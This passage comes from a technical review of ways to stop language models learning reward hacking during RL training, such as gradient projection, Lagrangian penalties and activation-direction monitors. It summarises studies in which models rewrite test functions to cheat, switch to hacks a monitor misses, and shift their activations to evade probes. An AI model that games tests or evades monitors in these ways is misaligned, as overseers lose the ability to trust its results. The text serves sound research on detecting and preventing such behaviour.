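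PCRPO, by Gu and colleagues, softens the switch by adding a margin on each side of the limit. It follows the reward gradient when the cost is below the margins and the cost gradient when it is above them. Within the margins, it combines both gradients using the two-way projection described in the first section.

All five methods push misbehaviour back down when it exceeds the limit. One-sided projection only keeps it from rising. The difference is easiest to see in PCPO, which in its simplest version corrects a reward step Δ as follows:

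Δ′ = Δ − max(0, (g_B · Δ + B − b) / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

Without the term B − b, this is one-sided projection applied after the optimizer. The extra term lets B rise when it is below the limit and forces it down when it is above. The table gives the predicted results from three starting levels of B, with the same gradients as before, a reward step of (0.03, 0.04), and a limit of 0.15.

| B before the step | B after: one-sided projection | B after: PCPO | Reward gain: one-sided projection | Reward gain: PCPO |
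|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

One-sided projection makes the same correction in every row because it ignores the level of B. PCPO makes no correction in the first row, and in the last row it gives up almost all of the reward gain to return to the limit in one step. PCPO also recovers better from its own errors, because if noise or curvature gradually raises B, B − b grows and the next correction is larger.

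The extra term is also easy to measure because B is a single number. If the misbehaviour rate is 20 percent, a batch of 512 responses estimates it with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The direction g_B is much harder to estimate, as the previous section explained, and all of these methods still depend on it to reduce B.

### Which methods kept their limits

Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in 2019, they found that Lagrangian methods kept costs close to the limit more reliably than CPO did. CPO earned more reward but often exceeded the limit because errors in its local estimates accumulated.

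Gu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about Lagrangian training. They used OmniSafe, a toolkit built on Safety Gym, and tasks that reward a robot for moving fast but add a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. They compared PCRPO with PCPO, with a Lagrangian version of PPO, and with CUP, another method that follows a reward step with a correction towards the limit.

| Method | One-legged hopper | Four-legged ant |
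|---|---|---|
| PCRPO | Kept the limit, with the highest reward | Kept the limit, with reward comparable to the other methods |
| PCPO | Less safe than PCRPO, with lower reward | Kept the limit, with lower reward than PCRPO |
| CUP | Struggled to keep the limit, with lower reward than PCRPO | Did not keep the limit |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Struggled to keep the limit, with lower reward than PCRPO | Did not keep the limit |

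OmniSafe's developers had tuned the baselines' settings, so the baselines were not obviously weak. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and kept it constant during training. CUP and the Lagrangian method did badly, but identical settings can suit one method and handicap another, so the result is weak evidence of how well each could do. Gu and colleagues also did not test a range of fixed penalties, which would have shown whether some constant λ could match PCRPO.

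The conflicting results for Lagrangian methods are unsurprising because their behaviour depends on the starting value of λ and how quickly it changes, and settings that work on one task can overshoot on another. Two speed-limit tasks are too few to rank the methods, but they show that an automatically adapting penalty can still fail to enforce its limit.

Gu and colleagues also compared PCRPO with CRPO on a walking task and on one where a humanoid robot has to stand up. PCRPO earned more reward at lower cost on both. With fixed margins of 20 cost units on each side of the cost limit, the cost on the walking task settled at the edge of the margin. When the margins shrank to zero during training, the cost converged to the limit and reward stayed high.

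On the standing task, Gu and colleagues tested a version that projected only the cost gradient and left the reward gradient unchanged, the same priority rule that Munn and colleagues apply to regularisers in GCR-PPO. This version was less safe than PCRPO and earned less reward. Gu and colleagues attribute the rule to PCGrad, although PCGrad edits both gradients. They did not test the version a safety developer would use, which changes only the reward gradient.

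PCRPO comes with a proof that every update improves the sum of the reward and safety objectives. A large enough gain in reward could outweigh a rise in cost, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy stays within its cost limit. In practice, PCRPO relies on switching to the cost gradient alone when the cost gets too high.

### Language models with several rewards

The language-model experiments described earlier, by Deng and colleagues on reward hacking and by Niu and colleagues on safety training, did not include a tuned penalty. Neither did the October 2026 study *MCPDisCo*, which trained Qwen3-4B to find and use online tools.

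One of its rewards scores the relevance and coherence of the model's written reasoning, and the other scores the format and correctness of the tool calls. The method masks each reward so that it applies only to the tokens it concerns, and applies PCGrad's rule to the two gradients. The table converts the reported success rates on 95 test tasks into numbers of tasks. It lists the 12 travel tasks separately because they strongly affect the comparison.

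| Version | Solved, all 95 | Solved, 12 travel tasks | Solved, other 83 | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on these rewards | 15 | 1 | 14 | 1,762 |
| Masking without projection | 21 | 1 | 20 | 2,072 |
| No masking | 23 | 2 | 21 | 2,155 |
| Masking and projection | 25 | 6 | 19 | 1,664 |

Adding projection to the version with masking raised the number of solved tasks by four, with five more solved in travel and one fewer elsewhere. Each version was run only once, on live servers whose behaviour can change, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. The two gradients also stayed nearly perpendicular throughout training, which would leave projection little to remove.

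The effect on length is larger. The full method shortened the model's reasoning by 5.6 percent, while masking alone lengthened it by 18 percent. An explicit penalty on length would be the natural comparison, but *MCPDisCo* reports neither that nor a search over the relative weights of its two rewards. The paper's table labels the version without masking as lacking only the masks, but the text calls it the baseline that trains on the summed reward. If that version also used no projection, training on a simple, untuned sum of the rewards came within two tasks of the full method.

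In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on reward hacking directly, but did not compare them with projection. Their language models had already learned to exploit flaws in a reward model. They reconstructed the reward each model seemed to be optimizing from its responses, then used a sparse autoencoder to split that reward into labelled parts. They classed a part as hacking if it was unusually high on known examples of hacked responses, and continued training the models with several corrected rewards.

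In the table, the true reward comes from a separate reward model used as the standard of quality. The gap is the flawed reward minus the true reward. The last column comes from a separate test of excessive caution.

| Training | True reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4 |
| Flawed reward with KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2 |
| Hacking part removed from the reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8 |
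| Hacking part penalised with a fixed weight | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| Hacking part limited with a Lagrange multiplier | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8 |

Removing the hacking part means the reward neither encourages nor discourages hacking, much as projection keeps an update from encouraging or discouraging misbehaviour. Penalising hacking worked better, probably because the models had already learned to hack and needed training against it. The general KL penalty helped much less than the corrections aimed at hacking.

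The Lagrangian version did almost as well as the fixed penalty. Beigi and colleagues set the limit on hacking at 10 to 20 percent of its original level and had the multiplier adjust automatically. They present this as a way to avoid tuning the fixed weight by hand, though they do not report how thoroughly they tuned that weight.

Like projection, a Lagrange multiplier can therefore avoid a search for λ. The developer still decides how much misbehaviour to accept and, given the multiplier's failures on the robot tasks, has to check whether that limit holds.

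## Whether a measured direction captures the misbehaviour, and for how long

The penalties and limits in the previous section act on a misbehaviour score that the developer measures throughout training. A developer who projects against a fixed direction measures that direction once, and assumes that it represents the misbehaviour itself, not something that happens to accompany it, and that it stays accurate as the model's weights change. Recomputing g_B at every step avoids the second assumption but requires fresh examples of the misbehaviour throughout training. A direction taken from a few dozen written examples is far more convenient, because the developer can compute it before the model has ever cheated.

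### Testing a direction against nonsense

In 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card tried this on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model that was learning to solve programming problems by GRPO. A solution could cheat by defining its own test function, which replaced the official one. The researcher ran about 20 pairs of solutions, one cheating and one honest, through the model and subtracted the average activations of the honest solutions from those of the cheating ones to get a hacking direction. The researcher planned to use this direction for gradient routing, so that responses scoring high along it would update only a set of added weights that the researcher later deleted.

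The model cheated on 32 percent of held-out problems without routing, on 9 percent when the researcher routed with a random direction, and on none when the researcher used the hacking direction. But a direction built from pairs contrasting vampires with werewolves also reduced cheating to zero.

The problem came from the training setup. To save time, the researcher had added about four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch for the first 30 steps, alongside about 28 responses that the model wrote itself. Nearly all the cheating text therefore came from outside the model, while the model had written all the other text, so any direction that responded to unfamiliar text could pick out the cheating solutions.

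A developer who compared the hacking direction only with a random one would have wrongly concluded that it captured hacking, because the random direction did worse. Directions built from meaningful text tend to pick up whatever is prominent in a model's activations, such as the effects of its most recent training, which a random direction mostly misses. A placebo direction, built the same way as the hacking direction but from an irrelevant contrast, is therefore a more demanding test.

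The researcher then repeated the test on responses the model had written entirely by itself, from a run saved when it had just begun to cheat. The table shows how well each direction classifies cheating, as a score that combines precision (the share of flagged responses that cheat) with recall (the share of cheating responses that are flagged). The score gives more weight to precision and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

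| Where the researcher measured the direction | Vampires and werewolves | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | Fitted on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Layer activations | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Output of the added weights | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Inside the added weights | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

No direction built from pairs scored above 0.45, and even one fitted on the true labels reached only 0.69. The row for weight gradients matters most for projection, because projection operates on those gradients. In that row, the best real direction scored only 0.07 higher than the vampire direction, and the hand-written pairs scored much lower than the vampire direction.

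The earlier batch of 100 coding responses, 10 of them cheats, gives a rough idea of how well projection would work at such scores. Suppose precision and recall both equal the score, and the false alarms fall at random on the other 90 responses. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, with a score of 0.45, projecting against the gradient of the flagged responses would remove about 15 percent of the growth in cheating. With a score of 0.69, it would remove about 43 percent.

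The researcher also used the pairs to initialise two sets of added weights, one in the direction of cheating and one away from it. Deleting the first set after training reduced cheating from 53 to 20 percent. With the signs swapped, cheating was 22 percent, so the sign of the direction made little difference.

### A direction that tracked hacking closely

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) got a much better result with nearly the same loophole. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody prompted them to.

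The models cheated early, stopped, and later cheated in a different way. In roughly the first ten steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the answers, and the models' solutions failed them. The models then went back to honest attempts. After about step 25, with those attempts still rarely succeeding, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the return to cheating came sooner. A developer who built a direction from the cheats at step 5 would be using examples of a different trick from the one the models used after step 25.

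Wu and Tang avoided that problem by writing 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than code. In each pair, one sentence describes taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other does not. In one pair, the speaker's employer counts closed support tickets, and the speaker either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and kept the other 20 to check it. In the same way, they built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, but neither tracked the cheating nearly as well.

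The shortcut direction separated cheating responses from the rest with an AUC of 97.0. AUC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen cheating response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cheating one, so guessing gives 50. Placebo directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

They then used the direction to change the reward. Any response that scored above its group's average along the shortcut direction had its reward r replaced by

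r′ = r (1 − α σ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average, α sets the strength, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. But that score would be identical for every response to the same problem, so it presumably comes from the last token of the response.

The table compares this method with two alternatives. One removes the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it writes its training responses. The other penalises responses that a separate AI judge flags as exploiting the tests. The table reports cheating rates on test problems with the loophole open and solving rates on the same problems with it closed.

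| Training | Phi: cheats (%) | Phi: solves (%) | Llama: cheats (%) | Llama: solves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no protection | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Direction removed from activations | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Reward changed by shortcut score | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

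Changing the reward worked far better than removing the direction from the activations. The strength of the change also mattered a great deal, since raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi's cheating rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent. At α = 2, the value used for these results, the multiplier for a suspicious response lies between 0 and −1, so its reward becomes negative. A cheat that earns 3.5 points and scores one standard deviation above average ends up with −1.6, less than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles and fails. At α = 1 the same cheat would keep 0.94 points, still more than the honest failure gets. Similarly, in Grant and colleagues' experiment with the evil persona, pushing against a direction worked but neutralising it did not.

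Wu and Tang used placebo directions to check detection but not mitigation. The method penalises roughly half of the responses in every group whichever direction it uses, so a training run with the verbosity direction would have shown how much of the benefit depends on using the shortcut direction.

The direction may have done so much better here because of how common cheating was when each study measured it. The difference between this study's two models and Qwen3-4B probably isn't the reason, since Wu and Tang also applied their method to Qwen3-4B, where it reduced cheating from 79.0 to 18.1 percent. Precision depends heavily on how rare cheats are, but AUC does not. Suppose a direction has an AUC of 97, scores for cheats and non-cheats follow bell curves with the same spread, and the developer sets the threshold to catch 80 percent of cheats. If half of all responses cheat, there is about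 one false alarm for every 23 cheats caught. If one in 100 cheats, there are about four false alarms for every cheat caught.

The Qwen3-4B researcher tested directions when cheating had just begun, whereas Wu and Tang's figures cover runs in which cheating became widespread. A direction could therefore be good enough to recognise widespread cheating but too imprecise to prevent it from starting. Projection would interfere least with learning the task at that early stage. Neither study removed its direction from the gradients.

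### A direction that was right at the start

Concept directions in activation space can be very stable during reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang rebuilt their three directions from the same sentences after training, and each had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, even in the models that had learned to cheat. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions for everyday concepts such as "breakfast" and "police" through 200 steps of PPO, and in a late layer their cosines with the originals stayed above 0.96.

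Projection in weight space needs something else to hold still. It needs the direction of g_B, which depends on how the whole network turns its weights into behaviour, and g_B can turn while the concept stays where it was. The two-parameter model from the section on convergence shows what happens then. It has

R = −((x − 2)² + (y − 1)²)/2

B = x + y²/2

and starts at (0, 0). The misbehaviour gradient is g_B = (1, y), so at the start it is (1, 0). Suppose the developer fixes u = (1, 0) and never measures again. The task gradient is (2 − x, 1 − y), and removing its component along u leaves (0, 1 − y). Training therefore never changes x, and y climbs to 1. The model ends at (0, 1) with B at 0.5, although every step was perpendicular to u.

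The increase comes from the second-order term in the expansion of B around the starting point θ₀:

B(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ B(θ₀) + g_B · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the total change in the weights and H is the Hessian of B, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how g_B changes as the weights change. Projection sets the middle term to zero but does not constrain the last one. In the example, H has a 1 in the entry for y and zeros elsewhere, so moving by (0, 1) raises B by ½. After this move, g_B has turned to (1, 1), 45 degrees from u.

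Projecting against a fixed direction can also miss available reward. From (0, 1), a small step in the direction (1, −2) would raise R and lower B, but the projection prevents any change in x. Projection against the current g_B stops only at Pareto stationary points, while projection against a fixed direction can stop at other points.

The next table shows where the same model ends if the developer measures u again at regular intervals, with a step size of 0.01.

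| Direction measured again | Final R | Final B |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | −2.33 | 0.00 |
| Every 10 steps | −2.32 | 0.01 |
| Every 50 steps | −2.17 | 0.08 |
| Every 100 steps | −1.72 | 0.33 |
| Never | −2.00 | 0.50 |

Measuring every 100 steps does better on both objectives than measuring only once, and measuring every 10 steps is almost as strict as measuring every step. In general, if the model moves a distance m between two measurements, curvature can raise B by at most about ½Lm², where L is the largest curvature of B. Because this limit grows with the square of the distance, doubling the number of evenly spaced measurements along a path of a given length halves the limit on the total rise.

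### Curvature in the task

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe another way in which curvature can damage safety, and they draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. They consider a model that starts out with perfect safety behaviour and then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated task. For a small weight change Δ the loss of safety is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the probabilities of the model's answers to safety prompts. Let P be the projection onto the leading eigenvectors of F, the most sensitive directions, and let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The theory assumes three conditions at the starting point:

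1. A few directions carry almost all of the sensitivity, and F is large along each of them.
2. The first fine-tuning step nearly avoids those directions, so ‖Pg‖ is at most a small number ε.
3. The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds. In symbols, ‖F^(1/2) P (∇g)g‖ is at least γ, a positive number.

The product (∇g)g is the rate at which the gradient changes as the model follows it. It appears in the expansion of the training path after a time t:

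θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + O(t³)

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, by condition 2, but the second does, by condition 3. The model's displacement along those directions, weighted by sensitivity, is therefore at least about γt²/2. Since safety loss depends on the square of the displacement, Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. At that rate, training for twice as long would increase safety loss by 16 times as much, which would make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

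A small example shows the mechanism. Let the reward be R = y + xy and the safety loss x²/2, with the model starting at (0, 0). The task gradient is (y, 1 + x), which starts as (0, 1) and so has no component along the sensitive direction x. As y grows, the gradient gains an x component. After a short time t, x is about t²/2 and the safety loss is about t⁴/8.

Springer and colleagues prove that, when the three conditions hold, unprojected training drifts into the sensitive directions at this rate for a short time. They describe the resulting damage as structurally inevitable, but condition 3 already assumes that the path bends toward those directions. The drift exceeds the leftover first-order term only once t passes about 2ε/γ.

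The paper's proof does not establish the fourth-power law, because it bounds an error term in the formula for safety loss only by a multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the growth that the law predicts. A more precise expansion might fix the proof.

The theorem concerns training that only starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If the developer removes those directions from every update, the model never moves along them, however the task gradient turns. In the small example, removing (1, 0) at each step keeps both x and the safety loss at zero. Projection with a fixed subspace therefore prevents the drift described in the theorem, but it can still fail if the sensitive directions themselves change, as discussed earlier. An appendix extends the theory to sensitive directions that rotate, provided that γ is large enough compared with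 the rotation, but it still considers training without projection. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that developers continually update to follow the sensitive subspace. The theorems do not establish their broader claim that existing defences cannot detect the effect.

The experiments don't test projected training either. They first show that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix in each block of weights, which confirms condition 1. Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B are then fine-tuned on seven datasets, and an overlap score measures how much of the final weight change lies along sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, the score did not clearly track the damage.

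In two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA, the harmfulness rating on a five-point scale was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage is inevitable. Springer and colleagues did not plot damage against training time or measure γ, which they considered too computationally demanding. The product (∇g)g need not take much computation, because a developer can approximate it by measuring the gradient at two points a very short step apart.

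### How long directions last in real models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide independent evidence that safety is concentrated in few directions and that its geometry changes quickly. In their base model, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity for refusing harmful requests, against 27 percent for answering science questions. After they fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmless examples, the largest sensitivity in one weight matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science. Across their experiments, compliance with harmful requests rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7 percent.

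These measurements give the size of the sensitivity, not how far its direction turned. Still, a subspace chosen for its sensitivity before training may leave out what matters 100 examples later. Guo and colleagues also found that examples with low gradient conflict did about as much damage as high-conflict or randomly drawn ones. Choosing low-conflict examples at the outset differs from projecting at every step, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on a single early measurement of conflict.

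Inside the damaged models, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. A developer who checked only whether the refusal direction was intact could therefore have missed that the model had stopped refusing.

Other studies found that the activation directions themselves moved. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three language models on reasoning problems and general conversation for ten epochs, remeasuring the refusal direction along the way. The direction drifted steadily in all three models, fastest in the first epoch and strongly in the layers near the output. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes that had worked on a model fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. Training against a probe can be worse still. In *Alignment via Training Against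 Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful outputs altogether, and probes updated along with the model rotated by as much as 90 degrees.

The two results showing stability came from reinforcement learning runs of 200 steps, so they are weak evidence about runs of several thousand. They also concern concepts that the training did not target. If a developer blocks or penalises a direction, that creates pressure during training to move the misbehaviour away from it.

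*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a safety gradient keeps its direction during supervised fine-tuning, using four models and four ordinary tasks. It took the largest components of the gradient in each weight matrix and calculated their cosine with the same components measured later. After 16 steps the average cosine was above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of model and task, and it declined gradually after that. By the rule in the section on noise, projecting against a direction with a cosine of 0.8 removes 64 percent of the harmful component, so the direction can lose about a third of its effect within a few dozen steps.

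Fixed subspaces did poorly in the same experiments. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B without protection raised the success rate of harmful requests from 24.0 to 33.5 percent, averaged over the four tasks. Three competing methods that used a subspace fixed before training ended between 29.0 and 32.1 percent, so even the best prevented less than half of the rise.

### Measuring the direction again

Qi and colleagues refresh their directions every 16 steps. Between refreshes, they shrink the parts of each task update that would harm safety and leave the helpful parts alone, much like a partial one-sided projection. The table shows how the interval affected the results, averaged over the four models and four tasks.

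| Steps between refreshes | Harmful requests that succeed (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 78.7 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 79.5 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 80.7 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
| 24 | 11.7 | 80.8 |

Safety worsens faster once the interval between refreshes exceeds 16 steps, while the task score stops improving. But each refresh in this method includes an extra step designed to make the model safer. Refreshing more often therefore adds safety training as well as keeping the directions fresher, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

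Sun and colleagues' method for protecting general abilities has no such extra step, so it gives cleaner evidence. In the preference training described earlier, never refreshing the directions more than halved the score on factual questions. Refreshing them less often also lowered that score, from 3.49 with a refresh every two steps to 2.91 with one every ten. Instruction following, however, scored 63.4 with a refresh every five steps and only 59.9 with one every two, which was lower than without any projection.

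Refreshing also made training slower. When Sun and colleagues refreshed every 30 steps in supervised training, the run took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49, about 60 percent longer, even though the model processed only 11 percent more text. A run that mixed in enough general data to protect the same abilities took over four hours.

In reinforcement learning, finding examples of cheating may take more compute than calculating gradients. If the model cheats in a fifth of its responses, every batch already contains enough examples for a new estimate of g_B. If it cheats once in 1,000 responses, collecting ten examples takes about 20 batches. Refreshing the estimate every 16 steps from newly sampled responses would then more than double the amount of sampling. Refreshing it every 100 steps would add only 20 percent, but the estimate would get up to 100 steps old.

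A developer could refresh the direction only when it has moved too far, but would need to allow for sampling noise when measuring the movement. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, their cosine with each other will be about 0.81 even if the true direction hasn't moved. If the developer refreshes whenever that cosine falls below 0.8, noise alone could trigger a refresh that doesn't improve the estimate.

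A re-estimated direction can also be worse than the one it replaces. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests even while the training randomly removed the refusal direction from their activations. They checked whether adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests and whether removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. When they re-estimated the direction during training, it was unstable and often failed these checks, so they went back to one computed beforehand. This is an extreme case because the training removed the same direction they were measuring, but the two checks would be useful to anyone who re-estimates an activation direction.

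Activation directions can be refreshed without new labels when the model changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* ran the same text through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, between the two sets of activations. The map restored the old probes' accuracy in all nine cases. Because it only translates an old direction into the new model's activations, it would help with drift but not with a new form of cheating that the original examples didn't cover.

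Du and colleagues instead tried to keep the direction from moving. They added a penalty for changes in how far the model's activations extended along the original refusal direction. A mild penalty reduced the drift and preserved more of the model's safety without hurting task performance. A penalty about ten times stronger made the model safer, but it learned the task less well. Because most of the drift came early, they got better results by applying a strong penalty at the start and then relaxing it.

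Refreshing the directions is riskier for a method that allows only trusted ones. In Deng and colleagues' method, the choice of how many directions to trust already trades learning against protection. They report early positive results from updating the trusted set during training, but give no figures. The updates would have to come from data that the developer knows to be clean. If they came from the reinforcement learning run itself after the model had begun to exploit the loophole, they would add the exploit to the trusted set.

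## Side effects that the projection does not measure

Even an accurate, recently measured direction controls only the misbehaviour score B that it came from. While B stays flat, a model can learn misbehaviour that the detector misses, fail to learn legitimate skills whose gradients overlap with g_B, or start behaving differently on tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers have measured these effects for reward penalties or for edits to activations, but hardly at all for gradient projection.

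### Misbehaviour the detector misses

When g_B is the policy gradient of a monitor's score, each projected step is also a step on a penalised reward, so what researchers know about penalties from imperfect monitors should apply to projection. Let U be the rate of a misbehaviour that the monitor misses, and g_U its gradient. One step on R − λB changes U by about

η (g_R · g_U − λ g_B · g_U)

The first term is the effect plain training would have on U, and the second is the side effect of the correction. As in the earlier three-part example, the correction slows the unflagged misbehaviour if it shares a mechanism with the flagged misbehaviour, and speeds it up if the two compete for the same responses.

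Either way, the side effect is proportional to λ. Projection uses λ_t, the smallest coefficient that stops B from rising, while a penalty that drives B down needs a larger one. Starting from the same model parameters, projection should therefore have the same side effects as such a penalty, but weaker.

The difference can become small over a whole run. Suppose that, of every 100 responses, the monitor flags 10 cheats and misses one. On some problems, another 26 responses pass honestly and the model can learn to solve the rest, while on others no honest attempt ever passes. Under the earlier simplifying assumptions for batches of coding responses, the share of each kind of response changes in proportion to its current size and to the gap between its reward and the average reward. The table shows the percentage of responses that cheat once training can no longer raise the average reward.

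| Training | Solvable problems: flagged | Solvable problems: unflagged | Unsolvable problems: flagged | Unsolvable problems: unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Plain | 27 | 3 | 91 | 9 |
| One-sided projection | 10 | 3 | 10 | 90 |
| Penalty (flagged cheats earn nothing) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 |

Projection works as hoped on solvable problems, where unflagged cheating stays near 3 percent and honest passes rise to 87 percent, compared with 70 percent under plain training. On unsolvable problems, the model ends up cheating every time, regardless of method, and the methods differ only in how much of the cheating the monitor detects. With projection, the monitor's reported cheating rate stays at 10 percent throughout.

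*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule, inspired by population genetics, to predict which behaviours will grow during reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of responses, with average advantage Ā (its normalised score relative to its group), gains log-weight

Δθ = κη π Ā

per batch, where κη is a single constant fitted to one training run. Because the gain is proportional to π, a common cheat pulls ahead of a rare one that earns the same reward. Plain training would then leave the unflagged cheat with less than the 9 percent in the table. Holding the common cheat down removes the competitor that was keeping the rare one rare.

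### Random and systematic errors

A monitor's random mistakes should harm projection less than they harm a penalty. Suppose the monitor is wrong on a random 30 percent of responses. It then flags 70 percent of cheats and 30 percent of other responses, so its average score is 0.3 + 0.4B and the gradient of that score is 0.4g_B. A penalty with a fixed weight therefore loses 60 percent of its strength. Projection depends only on the gradient's direction, which is still that of g_B, although the developer needs more responses to estimate it.

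Real monitors make systematic mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole, using ten random seeds per experiment. They penalised responses that a monitor flagged as hacking. The monitor was either a probe on the model's activations or a larger language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the resulting models solved far fewer problems legitimately than a model trained without the loophole.

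They also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. At 70 and 90 percent accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Random errors leave no pattern for the model to exploit. With the 90-percent monitor, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt. A hack that a real monitor consistently misses earns full reward every time.

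Models trained against the probe first used hacks that it had never been able to detect. Their activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores only after hacking had become common. Wong and colleagues then trained a better probe on examples from three earlier hacking runs. This probe suppressed hacking in new runs, but the activations still shifted about as much as they had with the weaker probe. The hacking rate can therefore be low even as the monitor becomes less reliable.

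In their experiments, interventions that gave the model more information about the monitor's verdicts suppressed hacking better, but the model also learned to evade them more often. Projection gives the model less of this information because it doesn't push the model away from flagged responses, so it may teach less evasion than a strong penalty. Hacks that the monitor misses still receive full reward.

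### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on unflagged hacking to test GRAFT, their gradient routing method. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle framed as a coding task. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. Because it also returns the code that checks the answer, it can earn full reward without solving the puzzle. Of the three kinds of hack, the monitor catches every instance of one and none of the other two.

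Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning included some examples of hacking, so that the model would begin to explore it in every run. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model hacked on 4.7 percent of attempts, and the flagged kind of hack occurred on 2.0 percent of all attempts.

GRAFT trains only the two sets of added weights described earlier, which are extra neurons in every layer. Flagged responses update only the set that the developer will delete, while unflagged responses update both. The monitor never changes the reward, so evading the monitor does not increase it.

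The model is also trained in an extra environment that has no loophole, with the removable neurons switched off, so that it still works once those neurons are gone. Ward and colleagues call this the anchor environment and used ordinary programming problems for it.

They compared GRAFT with these alternatives:

- no intervention;
- a reward penalty on flagged responses, at several strengths;
- inoculation prompting, using the best of several prompts;
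- preventative steering, which adds a hacking direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards;
- training only in the anchor environment;
- GRAFT without routing, in which every response updates both sets of neurons.

The experiment used three seeds for each alternative and eight for GRAFT. With no intervention, the model used the flagged hack on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. The reward penalty eliminated the flagged hack, but the model learned an unflagged one instead and used it on about 26 percent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. GRAFT without routing left the hacking rate at about 22 percent.

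With GRAFT, the model used the flagged hack on up to 38 percent of attempts during training. Deleting the removable neurons reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6 percent, below the starting rate. The model's solve rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version where hacking was impossible, similar to the best alternatives.

A developer would have struggled to spot the problem with the penalty. Ward and colleagues simulated a developer who sees only the reward and the flagged hacks and picks the best-looking model from the alternatives to GRAFT. That developer would choose a model trained with the penalty, even though that model hacks on 28 percent of attempts.

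### Smaller and larger models

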